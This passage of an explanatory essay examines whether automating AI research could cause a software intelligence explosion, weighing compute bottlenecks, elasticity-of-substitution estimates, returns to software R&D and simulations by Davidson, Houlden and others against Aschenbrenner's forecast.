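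Better intuition would reduce the number of experiments further. Aschenbrenner cites the AI researcher Jason Wei, who thinks people who can get the many details of a large run right on the first attempt are 10 to 100 times as good as other researchers. Automated researchers might also learn to predict from the first 1% of a large run whether it will succeed. The Amazon-led study of experiment records, the best measurement so far, found a much smaller gain of about 16%.

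Finally, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Each tenfold gain in training efficiency gives the researchers ten times as much effective compute for experiments. They could also try out new kinds of reinforcement learning on small models, and skip much of the large-scale testing that labs do to confirm minor gains before an annual release. He suggests that better methods for training across scattered chips might let them use the inference fleet for experiments as well, for another tenfold increase. Some of that compute would have to be taken from running the researchers themselves, since they run on the inference fleet.

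### Why academics contribute so little

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the counterargument he finds most compelling. At least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress in frontier algorithms. If extra labour would speed up progress so much, the academics should be contributing more. Bradbury argues that they lack the compute to do so.

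Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable in quality, and that until recently most of the field did not work on language models. Those who did had no access to what the laboratories had learned about training them. They often compared a new method with a badly tuned baseline, so nobody could tell whether it was an improvement. Automated researchers would work inside the laboratory, faster than any academic and with access to all its past experiments. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, though DeepMind's algorithms did not seem to be improving much faster.

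The reply about access partly supports Bradbury's point, because the laboratories learned much of what they know from experiments that academics could not afford. The DeepMind rumour, even if true, doesn't count against him either, because if research needs both labour and compute, a laboratory that adds only compute will also gain little.

The comparison is still weak evidence of what would happen inside a laboratory. Academics outnumber laboratory researchers by tens to one, while Aschenbrenner asks about an increase of at least 100,000-fold. The work of academics who spent those years on other problems also shows little about what they would have achieved with a laboratory's problems and data.

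### Training runs that take months

Training time is a separate limit. A large training run took months in 2024, and extra researchers can't make a given run finish sooner on the same chips. If each run takes three months, a laboratory can complete at most four in a year, one after another. New algorithms don't produce smarter automated researchers until one of those runs is finished, although better tools and faster inference can help the existing researchers in the meantime.

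Aschenbrenner expects a laboratory to do only a handful of large runs during the year of an intelligence explosion, each using several orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvements found at smaller scale. The laboratory could also use some of these improvements to shorten its runs. With algorithms ten times as efficient, a 100-day run would take 10 days, which would use one of the laboratory's 5 OOMs.

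He finds the first option "kind of scary", because the models would improve in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. It is also risky for the laboratory, because the more OOMs it saves up between runs, the further it has to extrapolate from its small experiments, and a mistake could waste a quarter of the year. While a run occupies the training cluster, those chips also can't be used for any of the 100,000 experiments.

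### How tight the bottleneck would have to be

Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is labour and K is experiment compute, all set to 1 at their present levels. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is labour's share of the work. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is above 0, a laboratory can make up for missing compute with enough labour. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a), and more labour always helps, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

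When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. If K stays at 1, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Pace with a million times more labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.3 | 9.6 times | 10 times |
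| −0.2 | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1,000 times | No ceiling |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires ρ to be above about −0.3. At −0.4, a laboratory with a million times more labour would be within 2% of its ceiling, so adding still more would barely help.

The formula also shows a gap in Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He argues that automated researchers would raise the marginal product of experiment compute (the progress gained from one extra chip) tenfold, and infers that progress would be ten times as fast. That follows only if ρ is 0. When researchers are short of compute, an extra chip adds a lot of progress because compute is scarce. At ρ = −0.4, a million times more labour makes an extra chip about 11 times as productive but speeds up progress only 5.6-fold.

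The weight a matters almost as much as ρ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If a is a third, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 times to 7.6 times, and a tenfold gain is possible only if ρ is above about −0.18.

However, a laboratory can add compute. In this formula, tripling K triples the ceiling, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory limited to 5.7 times could reach about 17 times within a year by tripling its experiment compute, if ideas did not become harder to find in the meantime.

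#### Borrowing a value from other industries

Epoch AI took a value of ρ from American manufacturing, where one study implies about −0.4, and concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He had heard that economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, and gave several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

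The industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers of the same kind, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

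Davidson also points out that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking agents might reorganise a laboratory in days. They could also choose among several routes to better AI, such as small experiments, scaffolding or better data, and only one of these would need to use little compute. At the extreme, an unlimited number of agents could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves without running the experiment. This would be absurdly wasteful, but it means that limited compute for experiments cannot put an absolute ceiling on progress.

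He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could slow it a great deal once labour had grown by about 5 OOMs. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs in under a year without more hardware, despite this bottleneck.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust a number taken from manufacturing. They are less useful for deciding whether Aschenbrenner is right, because Davidson chose his range largely by judging which ceilings were believable. Based on conversations with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. Someone who doubts that labour alone could speed up research tenfold has no reason to accept those judgements, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could argue for a lower ceiling.

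### Estimates from the laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the borrowed number with one from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is another way of expressing ρ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

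Limited compute puts a ceiling on research progress if σ is below 1, but not if σ is above 1, because labour and compute can then replace each other easily enough to avoid one.

The method assumes that laboratories try to do their research as cheaply as possible. σ is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. It is large if the laboratory can easily replace people with compute, and close to zero if it needs both in fixed proportions.

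Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute in arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. When they measured it in frontier-sized experiments, dividing research compute by the compute a laboratory uses to train its models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and if σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

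The answers differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive as models quickly grew. Laboratories also put more of their budgets into compute. If compute is priced by the operation, they appear to have been switching to the cheaper input, but if it is priced by the experiment, they appear to have been paying more for something they could not do without.

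#### Which measure to believe

Whitfill and Wu note that if only the number of operations mattered, allowing for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result. This favours the second measure over the first, but the second is less reliable given the data they had. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. On that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

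Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments and other training whose results never reached a public product. The two figures probably reflect different ways of classifying the same work. An error in the ratio would barely affect the estimates if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

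Four months before their paper, Davidson argued that frontier-sized experiments could not be a strict bottleneck. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments each year, yet algorithms had kept improving. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect support him. If training runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the number of possible frontier runs falls by between a sixth and a third every year. That algorithms kept improving despite this decline is strong evidence against a σ of exactly 0, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5, because the number of researchers was growing rapidly over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

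He also argued that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so fixed compute doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested a similar adjustment by treating better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute. Their first estimate of σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 makes labour and compute complements instead of substitutes. The change matters less in practice than it may seem, because a σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, and with a = 0.5 the ceiling would be roughly 300 times the present pace, far above the tenfold gain that Aschenbrenner needs.

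The same 27 observations therefore imply no ceiling, a very high one, or no benefit from extra labour, depending on a few choices about measurement. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other modellers have set the problem aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, acknowledges that experiment compute could hold back progress but models only the replacement of human thinking by AI.

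### Whether more AI labour has sped up research

Laboratories have begun to run something like the experiment that the economists lacked, because their AI labour has grown far faster than their supply of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had risen 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost $150,000 over 250 working days, as much as many programmers earn.

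Spending measures how much labour the researchers used, so it can't show whether the research went faster. Anthropic's figures cover both. Its staff estimated that their productivity had risen 12-fold, and benchmark scores improved 1.9 times as fast as before. If both figures are accurate, a = 0.5, and the growth of compute didn't change, the CES formula gives a ρ of about −0.9. Research could then go at most a little over twice as fast as before, and Anthropic would nearly have reached that limit.

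That conclusion depends almost entirely on the staff's estimate. If they were really 4 times as productive, the same acceleration gives a ρ of about −0.2 and a ceiling near 32 times. The calculation also attributes all progress to research, though some comes from larger training runs. So research itself probably sped up by more than 1.9 times, which would raise ρ in both cases.

METR tested agents on a task with cheap experiments: speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors to an open competition had already cut its training time 33-fold in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a version that people had already heavily optimised and made only small contributions.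 According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the fruit within its reach, but more time doesn't help it reach higher. In the NanoGPT test, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. A million copies of them would not count as a million times more labour in the sense Aschenbrenner meant, so their failure is weak evidence of how a million Alec Radfords would cope with a shortage of chips.

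#### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues also asked how much improvements in models would have to boost research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. By their figures, better algorithms triple training efficiency each year, which adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and laboratories have had to triple their research effort each year to achieve this. Models could supply that growth in effort only if a 7-point gain tripled research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

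The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only labour, and experiment compute is a large part of research effort. If labour makes up a third of research effort and ρ is 0, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

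But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models seem to help more than earlier ones. The staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled within a few months. If their models improved by fewer than five points in that time, the latest gain was more than 15% per point, before adjusting for exaggeration and for labour's share of the work. In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

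A laboratory could settle much of this by experiment. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour at random, and suggest using agents instead of extra staff to keep the cost down. They also describe a version that requires no compute, in which a laboratory asks its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

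## Diminishing returns and the software intelligence explosion

Even with all the experiment compute they needed, automated researchers could run short of good ideas. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. But each improvement in AI software lets a laboratory run more researchers, or smarter ones, on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up or dies out after full automation depends on which effect is stronger.

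Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the laboratory can run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

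If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and in theory the laboratory completes infinitely many doublings in eight months. Doublings get faster only if the factor is below two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

### How r decides between a fizzle and an explosion

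The returns to software R&D, written r, are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If S is software quality and E is all the research input so far, S grows in proportion to E^r.

To double S, a laboratory has to multiply E by 2^(1/r). The research needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. If research effort grows in proportion to software quality, the laboratory also gets twice as much research done per month after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra effort gives the change in the time each doubling takes:

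2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, this is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. A first doubling that takes 30 days is followed by one of 21 days and one of 15. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 months in total, though real software would reach some limit first. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

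Software progress can be fast even if it later fizzles out. With r at 0.7, software improves 32-fold in 300 days. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to a year of recent progress in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. After that, progress would slow considerably.

The reasoning comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which economists use to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century although the number of researchers kept rising. Its central equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

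growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well people can share the work. If λ is 0.6, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate work or have to wait for others.

In this equation, r is λ/β. When AI does the research, I grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The simpler formula above assumes λ is 1. A smaller λ makes either an explosion or a fizzle more gradual but doesn't change which one happens.

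The equation also gives a quick way to estimate r from past data. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

### Aschenbrenner's estimate

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on such models as an economics researcher, accepted that ideas get harder to find. One objection he considered is that automated researchers might therefore only keep progress going at its present rate. He replied that keeping up the trend for another four years might take thousands of researchers at a laboratory, whereas automation would supply 100 million. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if so large an increase were just enough to keep the pace constant.

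The other objection is that progress would accelerate at first and then fizzle. His reply was a rough estimate of r. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years. He thought that research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold over such a period, from tens of people to hundreds, and possibly less after allowing for their quality. That gives

r = log(100) / log(10) = 2

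so each doubling would take about 0.71 times as long as the last.

The estimate is sensitive to the headcount. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in OpenAI's staff of about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or roughly 30-fold in four years. With that growth and the same 100-fold progress, r would be about 1.35. It is also unclear whose staff to count, because a laboratory's algorithms improve partly through ideas from other laboratories and universities.

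#### A large one-time gain

Aschenbrenner also argues that even if r is below 1 and the feedback loop eventually fades, a million-fold increase in research effort might still bring many orders of magnitude of progress. Economists call this a "level effect". He compares it to a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP. The country grows much faster for decades before its growth rate returns to normal, and it ends up far richer.

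If research effort has more than doubled every year, all research so far amounts to roughly one year's work at the current pace. A year with a million times more effort would then increase cumulative research about a million-fold, or by 6 OOMs. By the definition of r, software would improve by 6 × r OOMs, which is 4.2 OOMs if r is 0.7 and 3 OOMs if r is 0.5, even if the number of researchers grew no further. The 5 OOMs that Aschenbrenner considers plausible would require an r of about 0.83.

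This argument is stronger than his estimate of r because it works for a wide range of values. It assumes that a million times more labour means a million times more research. Scarce experiment compute and duplicated work would reduce the gain, though less than one might expect. If a million times more labour initially sped up research only 63-fold, the first year would still yield about 3.5 OOMs at an r of 0.7, compared with 0.5 OOMs in an ordinary year.

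#### How far algorithms could improve

Both arguments also depend on software having room to improve. "Situational Awareness" rules out 25 OOMs of further algorithmic progress, since someone could then train a model as good as GPT-4 with only a handful of arithmetic operations. Aschenbrenner thought 5 OOMs were quite possible, because they would take only another decade at the usual rate.

He pointed to obvious waste in the models of 2024. Llama 3 used as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. Models also reasoned by writing out their thoughts, which is surely less efficient than reasoning internally. Human brains learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. These examples make it unlikely that software was already near its limit, but they don't show how hard it would be to find the improvements.

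### Estimates from chess, vision and other software

Shortly before his essays appeared, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI made more careful estimates of r in *Estimating Idea Production*. They compared several statistical methods and applied them to the US economy, the chess program Stockfish and several other kinds of software. For software, they measured the reduction in computing power, or in one case data, that a program needs to reach the same performance. The table gives their central estimates, most of them as Eth and Davidson report them. The last column applies the simple formula above.

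| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | 8 times |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
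| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, and all are far above the estimate for the whole economy. The estimate for image recognition, probably the most relevant to modern AI, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit both a fizzle and a rapid explosion. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI's preliminary internal work suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

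The ranges don't capture all the uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues warn that they often don't know whose research to count. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group lowers the estimate of r.

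In Erdil and colleagues' data for the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. But the two series rose together so steadily that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. From these data alone, Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity, though economists have other reasons to believe that research matters.

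Other modellers have used the software estimates anyway. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25 and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### ASARA and Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson call the system that would start the loop ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". It could replace any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. To qualify, a system must be able to do every essential task without people, including choosing research questions, designing and running experiments, and testing and refining the resulting models.

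ASARA does not need new chips to improve itself. Eth and Davidson define software to include training methods, data, fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolding. A laboratory can run improvements to any of these on chips it already owns, whereas new chips have to be manufactured. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to find out whether software improvements alone could drive an explosion. In practice, laboratories would probably keep adding chips, which would make an explosion more likely.

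They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two trends: the computing power needed to train language models halves about every eight months, and the cost of running them halves about every 3.6 months. With ASARA, the doubling time might initially fall to a month or two. The first version might be much less impressive, though. If it needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

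To estimate r, Eth and Davidson start from a value of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust for gains it leaves out. Post-training techniques multiply the benefits of better training algorithms, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by a similar amount, since a model that can do something new is often more useful than a cheaper version of the old one. They conclude that r is currently about 1 to 4.

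They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because past progress took place while computing power was growing fast. Without new chips, researchers could not keep running more experiments or moving to larger scales of computing, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. At the bottom of this range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" with fixed hardware, but say nobody can be confident either way.

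Their other comparisons show how loosely the evidence constrains r. For algorithms in general, they divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The result is about 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution, since most programmers build products and few try to find faster algorithms.

### How fast and how far it might go

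Knowing that r is above 1 is not enough to predict how much progress to expect. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They simulated progress after a laboratory deploys ASARA, holding computing power constant and assuming no pauses for safety checks.

ASARA needed a more specific definition, because replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI would have a much smaller effect than replacing each with a million. In the more specific definition, the laboratory replaces each human researcher with "30 equally capable AI systems each thinking 30X human speed", which raises total research labour 900-fold.

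#### ASARA and the 100 million researchers

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 of these copies. At 30 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 900,000 people, less than a hundredth of the 100 million human-equivalents Aschenbrenner expected. The number of copies is modest by the standards of 2027 chip forecasts. Each copy would have to generate 50 tokens a second if people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 250 a second if they think at 500 a minute.

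ASARA also doesn't require every copy to match a top researcher like Alec Radford. Each group of 30 copies is as capable as the person it replaces, whether that person is brilliant or average. Davidson and Houlden think such a system might match the best people at coding but have weaker research taste.

Despite this much smaller workforce, Davidson and Houlden expect an initial speed-up close to the one in "Situational Awareness". Their median estimate is that software progress would become 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, while Aschenbrenner expected at least a tenfold speed-up from a million times more labour. A laboratory may therefore need far fewer than 100 million researchers to get the acceleration he described, or Davidson and Houlden may be too optimistic about what 900 times more labour could achieve with the same chips.

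Davidson and Houlden base the speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers. When the researchers were asked directly, their answers worked out to a tenfold speed-up in software progress on average. When they estimated separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and better small experiments, the average rose to 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI would have made some of the easier gains before ASARA arrived.

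#### From 1.4 to 1.2

For r, Davidson and Houlden start from the same image-recognition estimate as the earlier paper, but put a number on each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training techniques bring further gains | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | − 1 | about 3 |
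| Researchers can't move to new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60% that progress initially accelerates.

The table looks more precise than it is. The factor of two in the second row is a judgement call between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the factor were 1.7 and the later reductions stayed proportional, r would end up at about 1.02, almost exactly on the dividing line.

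Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for efficiency alone and get about 1 to 2. The last three reductions, which they don't apply to this range, would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends on software making models more capable, because making them cheaper to run would probably not be enough.

Even when r is above 1, the simulated explosions build up slowly. The simulations use an exponent of 0.3 for additional labour, to allow for duplicated work and the share of progress that comes from experiment compute. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last. With r at 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

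#### The distance to the limits

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible. They estimate that ASARA would be 6 to 16 OOMs of training efficiency away from that point. If the distance is 11 OOMs, the middle of that range, and r starts at 1.2, r falls below 1 after a little under 2 OOMs. Progress would accelerate until then and slow afterwards.

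Davidson and Houlden arrive at 6 to 16 OOMs by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's learning over a lifetime takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations. If training ASARA takes 10²⁸, it is 4 OOMs less efficient than the brain, or 2 to 6 OOMs after allowing for uncertainty. They then estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be. People die before they can take in as much data as their brains could use, they spend much of their time on unrelated subjects, and they share knowledge slowly through language. Adding up these and other possible gains gives 4 to 14 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 4 to 10 because some may overlap.

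Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this is the most speculative part of their estimate. No one has measured an improvement nearly that large. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2's level of performance rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain. The brain shows that more efficient learning is possible, but AI might have to learn in a very different way to achieve it.

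#### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values for the speed-up, r, the limits and the exponent for labour. They estimate a chance of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of progress at recent rates, from software and compute combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress.

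The last column of this table shows what their range for the initial speed-up would imply if r had no effect and the pace stayed at its starting level.

| Overall progress | Time | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

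Over a full year, the feedback loop barely changes the chances. The runs that accelerate roughly cancel out those that slow down or reach the limits, so the 60% figure depends mostly on the guess about how much ASARA would speed up research on the first day. The loop matters more over four months, when a burst of very fast progress can double the chance of gaining three years.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5 OOMs of algorithmic progress in a year falls between the two thresholds. It equals ten years of software progress, or five years of overall progress on Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, so their simulation puts its probability between 18% and 57%. Their figures make it a serious possibility, but give less reason to treat it as the main expectation, as Aschenbrenner did.

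They also tested a version in which the laboratory has to train each new generation of models from scratch. The laboratory uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, so progress both speeds up and slows down more gradually, but the results hardly changed. In another version, AI speeds up research step by step in the years before ASARA. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this version starts further from the limits and with a higher r.

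### Why r is still uncertain

All these estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Chan and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this makes it hard to separate the gains due to researchers from those due to their growing supply of chips. Some improvements, including the transformer, save a lot of computation in large training runs but little in small ones. Researchers may have found them worthwhile only because the runs kept getting larger.

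Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so research effort is L^0.5 × C^0.5. Doubling both doubles effort, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.41-fold, and software then doubles half as many times. So if experiment compute grew as fast as the research staff in the past, holding compute constant should cut r in half. Davidson and Houlden cut it by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. Halving it would have brought their final estimate down to about 0.8.

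They made a smaller cut because laboratories could not run more frontier-sized experiments in the past either. But nobody knows how much of past progress depended on those experiments. The equation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, while Whitfill and Wu have two estimates, one far below 1 and the other far above it.

The image-recognition estimate covers training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues argue that a proper estimate would include both. They also point out that economists have checked these growth models mainly against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster, and no data show whether the same equation would still hold.

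#### A newer estimate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses mainly inference efficiency. Its best single measure is the fall in computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, that measure gives an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year. It comes from a small number of open models over a short period, so the paper combines it with three estimates based on training. The combined figure is about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold:

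r = ln(2.5) / ln(2.4) ≈ 1.05

With the paper's unrounded figures, r is 1.07. The GPQA measure alone would raise it to 1.36. Both estimates cover a period when computing power was growing, so correcting for fixed hardware could easily bring either below 1.

This puts r closer to the dividing line of 1 than Aschenbrenner's estimate of 2 does, but it doesn't settle whether the true value is above or below that line. If r were slightly below 1, a laboratory could still get a large burst of progress, as his fallback argument shows, but that progress would be less likely to keep accelerating.

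Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish its total research spending and an index of what that money buys. Outsiders can estimate some of the spending from company filings, but they have no good way to adjust it for prices, because the price of computing power falls every year while researchers' wages do not.
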